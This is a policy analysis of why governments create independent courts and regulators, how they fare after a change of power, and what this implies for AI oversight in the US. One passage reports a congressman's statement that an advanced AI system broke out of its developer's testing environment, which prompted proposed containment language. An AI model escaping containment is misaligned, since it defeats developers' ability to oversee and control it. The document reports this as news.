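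### Why countries adopt constitutional review

These studies measure how independent existing judges are, but the theory was originally meant to explain why politicians give judges the power to strike down laws at all. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) come closest to testing that explanation. They recorded when 204 countries adopted constitutional review between 1781 and 2011, then compared several explanations. They found that domestic electoral politics helped explain adoption, but found no general evidence that countries adopted review because of new ideas about rights, because they were federations, or because other countries had done so.

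This study is probably the best statistical support for insurance as a reason for creating courts, since it covers over two centuries and tests other explanations directly. But it uses the state of party politics as a proxy for what politicians were thinking. Electoral politics also can't be the full explanation. The same scholars, Ginsburg and Versteeg, report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for review, including many in countries that are not democracies.

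Outside influence seems to matter more for the kind of court a country chooses. Across 172 countries between 1947 and 2019, those with common-law systems, which derive from English law, were less likely to create a separate constitutional court. Countries that worked with the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutions, were more likely to create one.

### When competition makes judges less independent

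In *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, Aydın (2013) found that political competition had opposite effects on judicial independence in strong and weak democracies. She compared 97 countries using averages for 2000 to 2008. She measured competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, and independence by expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. As competition went from its lowest level to its highest, predicted independence rose from about 4 to 7 in a strong democracy and fell from about 6 to 2 in a weak one.

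Her explanation is that the risks and benefits of interfering with judges vary from place to place. Voters will punish a government for interfering only if they hear about it, trust the courts enough to mind, and are able to vote the government out. Where the government controls the media and few people trust judges, it risks little by interfering. It can also gain more, because a party built around one person may not survive a ruling that bars its leader from standing for election.

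The evidence for the steep fall in weak democracies is thin. Only 13 of the 97 countries scored below 0.5 on competition, so there were few uncompetitive countries to compare with the rest. In countries with middling levels of democracy, competition had no clear effect either way. *(Re)examining the Insurance Model of Judicial Independence across Democracies* (Epperly, 2018) reanalysed Aydın's data and found that her results came largely from counting countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan as democracies. These countries held elections, but their rulers had tilted them heavily in their own favour.

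This makes the reversal less convincing as a finding about genuine democracies, but it may still hold where elections are real enough to threaten a government and courts are weak enough for the government to use. Maria Popova's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies* calls this "strategic pressure". In her account, a government that might lose needs obedient courts more and cares about more cases, because almost any dispute involving an opponent could affect the election. Competition also doesn't make judges any harder to pressure.

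Popova's evidence comes from lower courts in Russia and Ukraine around 2000. An independent judge should decide a case on its merits, whoever brought it, so she compared how often supporters and opponents of the government won in 252 disputes over who could stand for parliament and 800 defamation lawsuits against the media. Ukraine had closer elections and more biased courts. Candidates who supported President Leonid Kuchma had at least twice the advantage in court in 2002 that pro-Putin candidates had in Russia in 2003. Her interviews suggested that Russian politicians could have put as much pressure on judges but hadn't bothered.

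Measuring bias from rulings is a strength because it relies less on a court's reputation. But the comparison covers only two countries, and a secure government can still use the courts when it cares about a case. For example, Russia, the less politically competitive of the two, prosecuted the oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

*Insecure Institutions* (2022), which covers judicial crises in 18 Latin American countries, argues that insecure presidents gut judicial independence instead of strengthening it. The threat comes from opponents in the legislature, and a friendly court may help a president survive it. This suggests that presidents have a strong reason to control judges who can decide whether they stay in office, and that an independent court is more attractive as insurance when judges matter mainly after the president has left.

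Even reforms that strengthen a court can serve a government's immediate interests. *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, by Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, studied the careers of about 4,000 senior judges between 1900 and 2021. Reforms that gave courts more power often created vacancies, because they added seats or prompted judges to resign. The reforming party could then appoint loyal judges, as Mexico's president did in 1994. A researcher who counts every such reform as insurance against losing power will therefore overestimate how common that motive is.

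### Independence as a by-product

In Boston and colleagues' model, judges gain room to act because legislators struggle to pass laws, even if nobody wants insurance. Boston and colleagues tested this on 936 country-years from 44 democracies, using the same source of data on judicial independence as Epperly and Zeng and Davis.

Courts were more independent where more parties shared the legislature, as measured by the chance that two members picked at random belong to different parties. Courts were also more independent where seats changed hands more often. The test of insurance used volatility, meaning how much an election changed the parties' shares of seats, and found almost no relationship with independence.

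That last result is weak evidence about insurance. Boston and colleagues had volatility data for only 55 elections in 14 European countries, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Volatility also measures how much party support shifted, not what the government expected. It will be low when a government loses narrowly, even if the government saw the defeat coming and had good reason to seek insurance, and high after an unexpected landslide that the government saw no need to prepare for.

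The results for parties and seats are harder for supporters of the insurance theory to dismiss, because they come from the kind of competition these supporters often cite as evidence.

### Other reasons to want independent judges

A government may also want independent judges because they help it while it is still in office.

One benefit of independent courts is investment. A company will hesitate to build a factory if the government can seize it, and an independent court makes the government's promise not to seize it more believable. But a government can offer this protection without giving up much political power. Davis cites research on China, whose leaders have accepted some limits in commercial disputes but not in political ones.

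Courts can also take the blame for unpopular decisions. Legislators may pass a deliberately vague law and leave judges to settle the part that will anger voters. A government that loses such a case may be privately pleased. This is one reason Epperly and Zeng think the number of rulings against a government is a poor measure of how much a court constrains it.

Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, describes courts as a way for governments to overcome obstruction. Even a government that expects to win the next election may be unable to get what it wants because its own party is divided or its opponents run some of the states. Sympathetic judges can strike down laws that it can't repeal itself. The US Supreme Court has struck down well over 1,100 state and local policies but only about 150 federal ones, so it has often acted against the national government's opponents in the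 states. But when President George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002 and indicated which parts he hoped the court would strike down, it upheld most of the law.

Autocrats may also use courts to gather information. People who sue the government reveal what they are angry about and how well organised they are. This requires people to bring cases, but they don't have to win.

These explanations can all be true at once, and most predict that independent courts will be more common in some competitive countries. To tell them apart, researchers need to look at something other than competition.

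| Explanation | What would support it over insurance | What would support insurance over it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring investors | Judges are independent in commercial cases but obedient in political ones | Judges are independent in election disputes and trials of politicians |
| Shifting blame | Governments hand over divisive decisions but lose interest in stronger courts after losing an election | Governments that have just lost still try to protect judges |
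| Overcoming obstruction | Governments sure of re-election appoint active judges who share their aims | Governments lose interest in active courts as they become more secure |
| Gathering information | Courts accept many cases against the state, but the state almost always wins | Judges often rule against the state on matters that leaders care about |
| By-product of a weak legislature | Judges become more assertive without any new law protecting them | Legislators pass new protections as defeat becomes more likely |

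The timing of laws is especially useful evidence. Boston and colleagues suggest studying when legislatures pass laws that protect judges, because gridlock can benefit a court without such a law. The research on Mexican states' information laws compared dates in this way, but there seems to be no similar test of court reforms across many countries.

The severity of what leaders face after losing power may distinguish the explanations even better. A government concerned about investors, divided parties or blame for unpopular laws has no particular reason to care whether its predecessors went to prison. A good test would compare governments that have the same chance of losing and face equally divided legislatures, but whose predecessors were treated differently after leaving office. Researchers would still have to consider whether countries jail former leaders because their courts were already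 weak.

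## Does the protection survive the change of power?

A party that loses an election can no longer defend the court it created, and its successor decides what happens to that court. According to Whittington (2003), in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, a legislature should attack a court only if D > U + C, where D is how much the legislature loses from rulings it dislikes, U is how much it gains from rulings it likes, and C is how much attacking the court would hurt it politically.

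Suppose Red expects the court's rulings to hurt it by 5 and help it by 2, and attacking the court would set it back by 4 in votes and lost time. Red should leave the court alone, because an attack would spare it 5 but lose it 6, the 2 in helpful rulings plus the 4 in votes and time. If Red then wins a landslide and an attack would set it back by only 2, the total loss falls to 4 and Red should attack, even though the judges have behaved the same throughout.

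### The American courts that lasted thirteen months

In the election of 1800, President John Adams's Federalists lost the presidency and Congress to Thomas Jefferson's Republicans. On 13 February 1801, nineteen days before the handover, the outgoing Congress passed a Judiciary Act. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Judiciary Act of 1801*, the act created sixteen new judgeships with life tenure and let federal courts hear any case arising under federal law. It also cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five, which would have delayed Jefferson's first appointment.

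Adams filled the new judgeships in his last weeks in office. The encyclopedia entry *Midnight Judges* quotes Jefferson's complaint that "the Federalists have retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". The US constitution stopped the Republicans from firing the judges, so in March 1802 they abolished the judges' courts. The next month Congress cancelled the Supreme Court's coming term, allegedly to prevent a ruling on the abolition. The Supreme Court accepted the new arrangements in 1803. The judges who had lost their posts asked Congress for new duties and their salaries, but Congress did nothing.

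Attacking these courts was an easy choice in Whittington's terms. Federal judges had recently tried Republicans for sedition, so the party expected hostile rulings. It preferred state courts anyway, and Jefferson ordered a count of cases to show that the country didn't need sixteen more federal judges. Few people had come to rely on courts that were barely a year old, so the Republicans risked little by closing them.

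A second new court did survive. On 27 February, even closer to the handover, Congress created a circuit court for the District of Columbia, and Adams appointed its judges too. The Republicans left them in place, and in 1806 Jefferson made one of them, William Cranch, the court's chief judge, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Midnight Judges*. This court probably survived because the new capital needed one whoever governed it. After losing the election, Adams also appointed John Marshall chief justice of the Supreme Court, and Marshall stayed for 34 years. So a lame duck's choices can last if the successor needs the institution or would find it hard to remove. But an institution the successor finds useful may hardly restrain it.

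The Federalists may also not have passed the act mainly to protect themselves after losing power. Their defeat seems to explain its timing better than its contents. Whittington thinks the rush to pass it reflected the party's decline, but *The Midnight Judges* notes that the Federalists had wanted most of these changes throughout the 1790s. Six of Adams's nominees turned the job down, some because they expected a repeal, which doesn't suggest a well-organised plot. Congress brought back separate circuit judges in 1869 and the wider jurisdiction in 1875.

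### Bolivia's court and the limit on re-election

A successor, or an incumbent that never leaves, can also keep the court and use it. In Bolivia, the opposition accepted the 2009 constitution in exchange for a limit on how long Evo Morales could stay in office. The 2007 draft would have let him run twice more, but the final text allowed one more run and expressly counted the term he was already serving.

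In 2013 Morales's party passed a law saying that his first term didn't count toward the term limit. The constitutional court upheld it, and he won a third term. In 2017 the court set aside the limit itself, ruling that it violated the political rights in the American Convention on Human Rights. To determine what the constitution's framers had wanted, the judges relied on early drafts by Morales's party and ignored the later compromise. Verdugo points out that the judges' own decision quoted the head of the legislature saying that the limit had made the constitution's approval possible.

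The method of choosing judges helps explain this. Bolivians elect them, but only from candidates whom two-thirds of the legislature has approved. When the parties agreed on that rule, Morales's party couldn't reach two-thirds alone. It won more than two-thirds of the seats in December 2009 and could then choose every candidate without the opposition.

Verdugo (2019), in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance*, concludes that a regime may delay putting the insurance into effect, or use political and legal means to get rid of it later. He treats Bolivia's court as having done the opposite of its job, which assumes that its job was to provide this insurance. He found no direct evidence that the drafters intended that, and infers it from the fact that the court had to enforce the limits they negotiated.

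Hungary's two-thirds rule failed in the same way. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. It gave itself control over nominations to the constitutional court, enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen, and restricted its power to review tax and budget laws. A two-thirds rule protects the opposition only while no party holds two-thirds of the seats, and some electoral systems give a party that many for little more than half the vote.

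### Judges who change sides in Argentina

Capturing a court doesn't secure its loyalty for long. By December 2023, Morales had become a rival of President Luis Arce, his former minister. That month, new judges on the Bolivian court ruled that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election.

*The Logic of Strategic Defection* (Helmke 2002) explains why judges who depend on a government might turn against it. Argentina's Supreme Court justices formally had life tenure, but new rulers kept replacing them. The army replaced the whole court after its coup in 1976, and the elected government of Raúl Alfonsín did the same in 1983. Justices served 5.6 years on average, compared with 16.3 in the United States.

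For judges in this position, the main danger is the next government. In Helmke's model, a government appoints judges, who then rule for or against it. Chance determines who governs next, and that government decides whether to punish the judges. A judge who only wants to avoid punishment should side with whoever is more likely to govern next. If the government's chance of losing rises above 50%, its appointees should start ruling against it. They have less reason to do so if the opposition wants similar policies, because it won't mind rulings that helped its predecessor.

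Helmke tested this on 7,562 votes that justices cast between 1976 and 1995, in cases where the state was a party or someone had challenged a current president's decree. Votes against the government became significantly more common towards the end of weak governments, both military and elected. Judges might also get bolder because a weak government can't punish them. But Helmke predicted that strategic judges would concentrate their votes against the government in the cases the incoming government cared about most, and reports that comparing types of case supported the strategic explanation.

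Obedient judges may therefore abandon a party before it leaves office. Some Argentine judges even imprisoned the politicians who had appointed them.

Argentina's later history is more encouraging. *Overruling the Executive*, which draws on 125 interviews, describes how the Supreme Court blocked President Cristina Kirchner's attempts to expand her power between 2007 and 2015. The court built alliances with other judges, political parties, journalists and campaign groups. Its earlier instability evidently didn't prevent it from resisting a sitting president.

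### Mexico replaces its judges

Mexico's ruling party, Morena, replaced the country's federal judges instead of waiting for them to change sides. The Supreme Court had struck down several of the government's laws. In June 2024 Morena won the presidency by more than 30 points, and its coalition won more than two-thirds of the lower house with slightly more than half the vote. In September the coalition amended the constitution so that voters would elect every federal judge, and sitting judges would have to win an election to stay.

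Opposition parties, including the PRI, challenged the amendment. Seven of the eleven justices voted to strike down parts of it, but the rule the PRI had introduced in 1994 required eight. That rule had limited the court's power over the PRI while it governed, and thirty years later it also reduced the protection the court could give the party.

Mexicans elected a smaller Supreme Court of nine justices in June 2025, along with about half of the other federal judges. Only about 13% of voters took part. All nine winners appeared on printed voting guides circulated before the election, and the previous Morena president had nominated all three sitting justices who won. The new court began work that September, and the reform scheduled the remaining judges' elections for 2027. The low turnout and the voting guides are reasons to doubt the new justices' independence, but measuring it will take more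 than a year or so of rulings.

Morena's behaviour fits the insurance theory, under which a party that has just won by 30 points has little reason to seek protection. But the new justices have terms of at least eight years, so they could protect Morena if it loses the presidency in 2030. Helmke's work raises the question of whether they would, since judges who owe their seats to one party's organisation may look for another patron when that party weakens.

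### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independent agencies

American regulators have mostly relied on ordinary laws for their independence. For many agencies, Congress let the president remove a commissioner only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Donald Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without claiming any such reason. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

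The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* holds that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The majority considered the FTC's work clearly executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal at will.

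The majority also doubted that the protection had made agencies independent, since officials who don't answer to the president often become more subservient to Congress. That is a fair objection to the idea of agencies as neutral experts. It matters less if the protection is meant as insurance, because a party that loses the presidency but keeps Congress would want agencies to listen to Congress.

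The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections that are now on weak legal ground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court did not decide what happens to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or to officials below the top of an agency. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, noted that the majority made no exception for civil servants, although other precedents protect them.

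The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while she fights her removal. Ballotpedia reports that the final outcome will depend partly on the facts of her case. The Congressional Research Service says that the court upheld the board's protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, and it would probably fall under *Slaughter* if it could write and enforce rules for companies.

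The FTC already had five commissioners with seven-year terms, and both parties held seats. These features are supposed to make capture slow, but they gave no protection once the president could fire the commissioners he disliked.

Congress can still make an agency harder for one party to use. It can require Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party has three seats. The president then needs the vote of at least one member from the other party. He can fire the two members from that party, but the remaining three can't act until the Senate approves a replacement.

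For an AI regulator, the value of such a rule would depend on whether the law lets companies release models when the regulator does not act. If companies need permission to release a model, a regulator that cannot act blocks every release, and the president has a strong reason to fill the seats or seek repeal. If companies may release a model unless the regulator stops them, a president who dislikes oversight can end it by leaving seats empty.

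Congress could also take powers back from the agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that a president would probably veto such a law, and overriding the veto might take two-thirds of both houses. The Congressional Research Service says the court has never questioned general procedural rules such as the Administrative Procedure Act. Outsiders therefore still have some ways to challenge a regulator, even if they have no influence over who runs it.

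### How a surviving review system can help a hostile successor

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that a review system can survive a change of power and still help a successor abuse power. The paper considers governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. Because AI models are unpredictable, officials need standard tests and records to show that each decision is lawful. The tests either pass a proposed action or flag it to be delayed, revised or blocked.

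Suppose a new president wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, many officials would have to help, and some may refuse or talk to journalists. If an AI system reviews the plan instead, the president's staff can keep submitting revised versions until one passes. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface", which is unrelated to aligning AI models with human values.

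In Peterson's model, an autocrat who takes power can succeed by breaking the rules openly, with probability F₀, or by finding harmful actions that pass review. The chance of failure for democracy is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s))

Here x is how much official activity goes through the system and s is how standardised the review is. η is how easily insiders can exploit standardised review, and μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist without it. More standardisation makes open abuse easier to catch, so F₀ falls. But it also makes the tests more predictable, so the autocrat learns more from each attempt.

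The figures below are invented, with x = 0.5, η = 1, μ₀ = 0.1 and F₀ = 0.6(1 − s)².

| Standardisation (s) | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that abuse within the rules succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 33% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 45% | 45% |

Standardisation helps a great deal at first because it exposes blatant abuse. Once standardisation passes about 0.62, little blatant abuse is left to prevent, and further increases help the autocrat more than they help anyone trying to stop him.

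Peterson recommends keeping the records but limiting what insiders can learn from them, because in the model, risk falls when outsiders can check records and rises when insiders can study uniform criteria. A government could restrict how many versions political appointees may submit, separate the people who test an action from those who carry it out, and let courts reverse abuses quickly. If such safeguards halved η, the risk with full standardisation would fall from 45% to 30%. Peterson expects governments to expand AI faster than they build these protections, and expects later governments to reverse only part of the expansion because rebuilding is expensive.

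Peterson's model is not based on data, and its main result holds only if standardisation leaves many legal grey areas. Peterson accepts that the danger can disappear if clearer rules shrink those areas fast enough. The argument is still a useful correction to the idea that New Deal Democrats could protect their policies by writing procedures for a Republican president to follow, though those procedures gave outsiders notice and a right to sue, and the danger Peterson describes is greatest when only insiders see the feedback.

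### When one side thinks the institution is an enemy

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a party that fears losing may still refuse a court whose judges have sided with its opponents. Epperly and Zeng suggest that this may happen when parties see politics as a struggle between incompatible worldviews.

Their example is the United States. Some Democrats believe that the Supreme Court obstructs left-wing policies and that its rulings on campaign finance, electoral districts and voting make it harder for Democrats to win. They may also doubt that the Court would protect them as well as it protected Trump in its 2024 decision on presidential immunity. A party that believes this sees itself accepting limits on its power in exchange for protection that only its rival will receive.

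This is a suggestion. Epperly and Zeng assume that independent courts burden every government equally, so their data can't be used to test it. A fair test would measure what each party thought of the court before anyone attacked it. Otherwise, a supporter of the insurance theory could excuse any failed prediction by calling the conflict existential. The repeal of 1802 fits the suggestion, since Jefferson's party already regarded federal judges as Federalist partisans.

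An AI overseer could end up in the same position if it had to decide whether chatbots favour one party's opinions. It would be safer dealing only with technical matters, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But a party about to lose power may worry most about its successor using AI for surveillance or propaganda, and an overseer that avoids political disputes can't protect against that.

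### Features that help an overseer last

These failures suggest several design features, all of which have drawbacks. The earlier formula gives a rough way to compare them. How likely an incumbent must be to lose before an institution is worthwhile depends on the ratio of protection to premium, s·a·L/c. An incumbent should therefore want a feature that makes the institution 50% more likely to survive only if it raises the premium by less than 50%.

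#### Appointments shared between rivals

Sharing an institution's seats, as the two sides did at Chile's central bank, gives a new government less reason to attack it. Bolivia and Hungary show that requiring two-thirds approval is a poor substitute. Reserving some seats for the opposition, however few votes it has, would be safer, provided that rule is as hard to change as the institution itself. But the incumbent would then have to accept its rivals' nominees while it still governs. The two sides may also deadlock or leave seats empty when they can't agree, and a new party that had no part in the deal has little reason to respect it.

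#### Staggered terms

If an oversight body's nine members serve twelve-year terms that end at regular intervals, a seat becomes vacant every sixteen months, and a new government would need between five and seven years to appoint a majority. The delay holds only if the government can't fire members or add seats. Argentina's Supreme Court had five justices in 1990, and two resigned. Filling those vacancies alone would have given President Carlos Menem two of five seats, but he enlarged the court to nine and appointed six.

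Long terms also keep bad appointees in office and can frustrate voters who have chosen a new direction. In AI oversight, an appointee whose technical knowledge is up to date today may also have fallen behind in ten years.

#### Secure funding

A successor can weaken an overseer without changing its legal powers, simply by freezing its budget. Whittington notes that Congress can't cut federal judges' salaries but can let inflation erode them. With 3% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its value. A freeze would weaken an AI overseer quickly, because it has to compete with AI companies for staff and needs expensive computing power for tests.

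Congress or a parliament could fix the overseer's budget for several years, adjusted for inflation, or let the overseer charge the companies it inspects. A fixed budget takes away a legitimate way to discipline a wasteful or incompetent agency. Fees make the overseer depend on the companies' continued success, which might make it reluctant to stop a profitable product.

#### A right for losers to bring cases

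An independent judge can't help a party that has no right to bring its case. Mexico's Congress had the right, as a body, to challenge the president's electricity decree in 2002, while South Korea's opposition failed in its dispute because its legislators sued as individuals. A law could let opposition parties demand an audit of how the government uses an AI model, and let a court order the government to answer.

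This hurts the incumbent immediately, since its opponents will use the same right to delay its programme. A high threshold for bringing cases reduces the number of weak ones but excludes a badly beaten opposition, which may need protection most. As Bolivia shows, access to a court gives little protection if the government has chosen all its judges.

#### Several bodies at different levels

A successor that controls the national government may not control the states, the courts or an international organisation. *Trump v. Slaughter*, for instance, concerns federal officials and doesn't let the president fire a state regulator. Suppose three bodies could each provide the protection alone, and each has a 50% chance of surviving. If those chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one survives. By the rule above, the incumbent should prefer three bodies to one as long as their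 combined premium is less than 1.75 times the premium for one.

The calculation is too optimistic if one election can change all three. A party that wins the presidency, the legislature and most states in the same year may be able to disable them all at once, and the chance that any survives falls back towards 50%. Several overseers can also give companies conflicting orders, repeat one another's tests, or each assume that another is watching. Companies that object will have good arguments for a single national regulator, but a future government would then have only one institution to capture.

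## Would a government about to lose power bind itself on AI?

President Joe Biden's main rules for AI lasted less than fifteen months. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that required companies training the largest models to report them to the federal government and share their safety test results. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is only a president's instruction to the executive branch, so the next president can cancel it with a signature.

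### Why Biden relied on an order

Biden knew that the 2024 election might be close, so the insurance theory predicts that he would look for limits his successor couldn't cancel. Those would have required a law, and Biden said when he signed the order that Congress still needed to act. He probably couldn't have gotten such a law passed, because Republicans ran the House and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. It would have needed votes from Republicans, who had a good chance of taking over the executive branch with its powers intact.

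An executive order also barely constrains the president who issues it, because he can amend it whenever it gets in the way. To get real protection, Biden would have had to accept a law that neither he nor his successor could amend.

There is little sign that he wanted one for that reason. The closest thing to insurance came in March 2024, when the White House budget office told agencies to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that fell short. These rules limited the government itself, which is what a party about to lose power should want. But they were instructions within the executive branch, and Trump's budget office replaced them in April 2025.

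Congress could have written one part of Biden's system, the AI Safety Institute, into law. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to test models with the companies' agreement. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give it a basis in statute, but neither chamber passed the bill. The institute still outlived Biden's order because the new administration had a use for it. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Keeping it did not restrain Trump, because it had no power to compel anyone.

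### Trump's order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president can't override state laws alone, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. So the order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a draft bill that would *preempt* state AI laws, meaning that national law would displace them, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

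California, New York and Illinois have the laws most relevant to dangerous models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They bind developers, not presidents, so they can't stop a federal government from misusing AI. But they would preserve some oversight of companies if a president let the federal regulator collapse.

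Republicans could have the same use for state laws. If Democrats win the presidency in 2028, Utah and Texas may want AI rules that the federal government won't write. A party worried about losing federal power should therefore hesitate before taking power away from the states. Trump's order suggests he wasn't thinking about this, or cared more about one national rule while he was in office.

The next president can cancel this order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's, but some of its effects could last. If the Justice Department persuades the courts that a state law is unconstitutional, a new president can't revive that law.

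### What the theory predicts after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They take over in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so the Republican majority is a lame duck until then. Republicans keep the White House until January 2029.

The Republican Party is not in the same position as Blue with ten weeks left. An AI overseer would mainly limit the executive branch and the companies, and Republicans still hold the executive branch. Trump can also veto bills the new Congress passes. The party should fear losing the presidency in 2028.

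The two-term model gives a rough idea of how much that should matter. Republicans have only half a presidential term left, so this term's premium would be half as large. If the other illustrative values stay the same and the overseer is certain to survive, accepting oversight becomes worthwhile at about a 26% chance of losing, down from about 35%. If the overseer has an even chance of surviving, the threshold falls from about 60% to 44%. A party expecting a close race in 2028 might reasonably accept oversight in either case, provided it thinks a Democratic president with unrestrained control of AI would be a serious threat.

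The party and the president have different interests, though. Trump would work under the overseer for the next two years, but he can't run again, and it would mostly protect Republicans who come after him. He should prefer arrangements he can change. Republican members of Congress who expect to be there in 2029 have more reason to want a law. They also have a reason to pass preemption before January, since a Democratic majority could keep it off the agenda.

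Democrats don't hold the presidency, so limiting Trump would restrain a rival rather than insure them against losing power, and they would give up nothing immediately. The test of their willingness to be bound is whether they accept rules that would also hamper a Democratic president. They also have some reason to wait for January, when they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for AI law in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). But waiting gains Democrats less than the election result might suggest, because they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

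### What happened in the lame-duck weeks

Neither chamber appears to have voted on a frontier AI bill between the election and 4 December. The main candidate was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. By early September the House had only referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

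Activity after the election was mostly drafting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to the release Targeted News Service carried. The same day Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a second proposal, the SAFE AI Act. On 4 December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described Democrats as looking ahead to what they might do.

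Trump had relied on measures he controlled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that he signed an order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. In September he announced another order and an accord with AI companies. He doesn't seem to have backed either congressional proposal after the election. The theory predicts this for a president with two years left, but a simple dislike of regulation would also explain it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had already reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

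#### Congress did restrain future governments, but not on AI

A lack of time can't fully explain the inaction. On 20 November the Senate passed a large bill on permits for energy and other projects and sent it to the House, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. Environmental lawyers at Earthjustice (2026) had complained before the vote that the bill had not had a single hearing. Section 1401 would let the government revoke a permit only in limited circumstances. Earthjustice objected that this would stop a future administration from reconsidering projects approved under Trump, even where the approval was illegal.

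This looks much like political insurance. Two Republicans and two Democrats put their names to the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) amendment, which contains the section. The rule could protect a wind farm from Trump and a gas pipeline from a Democratic successor. Another section would let developers sue a government that treated their type of project unfairly. The bill would restrain whoever governs, but it doesn't prove that the senators were thinking about losing power, because they also wanted more energy and faster construction.

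On 1 December the House voted 419 to 4 to let people sue the Justice Department over certain redactions in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to News From The States' *Trump’s DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files* (2026). So a lame-duck House with a Republican majority was willing to expose a Republican administration to lawsuits.

AI was harder in some ways. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had needed seven weeks to turn their June draft into a bill, and the revised text still wasn't ready. Few politicians can say what a hostile president would do to them with AI, whereas permit holders know exactly what one could take from them. Company lobbying may also have mattered.

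The inaction may count only modestly against the insurance theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a vote in these weeks was 40% with a strong wish for insurance and 10% without it. No vote is then one and a half times as likely without the wish as with it, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance of a strong wish from 50% to 40%. Congress could also still act before 3 January.

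#### Incidents as a rival explanation

The sponsors gave a different reason for acting. When the bill appeared in July, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A Democratic cosponsor then pushed for committee action in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Beyer also cited recent incidents in November.

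Accidents can't explain why the work began, because Obernolte and Trahan had already released their first draft on 4 June. Five days later, Trahan was already saying that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). But none of these sponsors mentioned wanting protection from a future government. Politicians seldom admit to this motive, as the dispute over Mexico's court showed, so whether their bills would provide that protection is a better guide.

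### The proposals, clause by clause

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator with continuing access to their records. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

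#### Who appoints, and who can dismiss

The regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, whom the president chooses and can fire at any time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the post, and that the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current budget is $15 million. The July bill authorised nothing for the new office.

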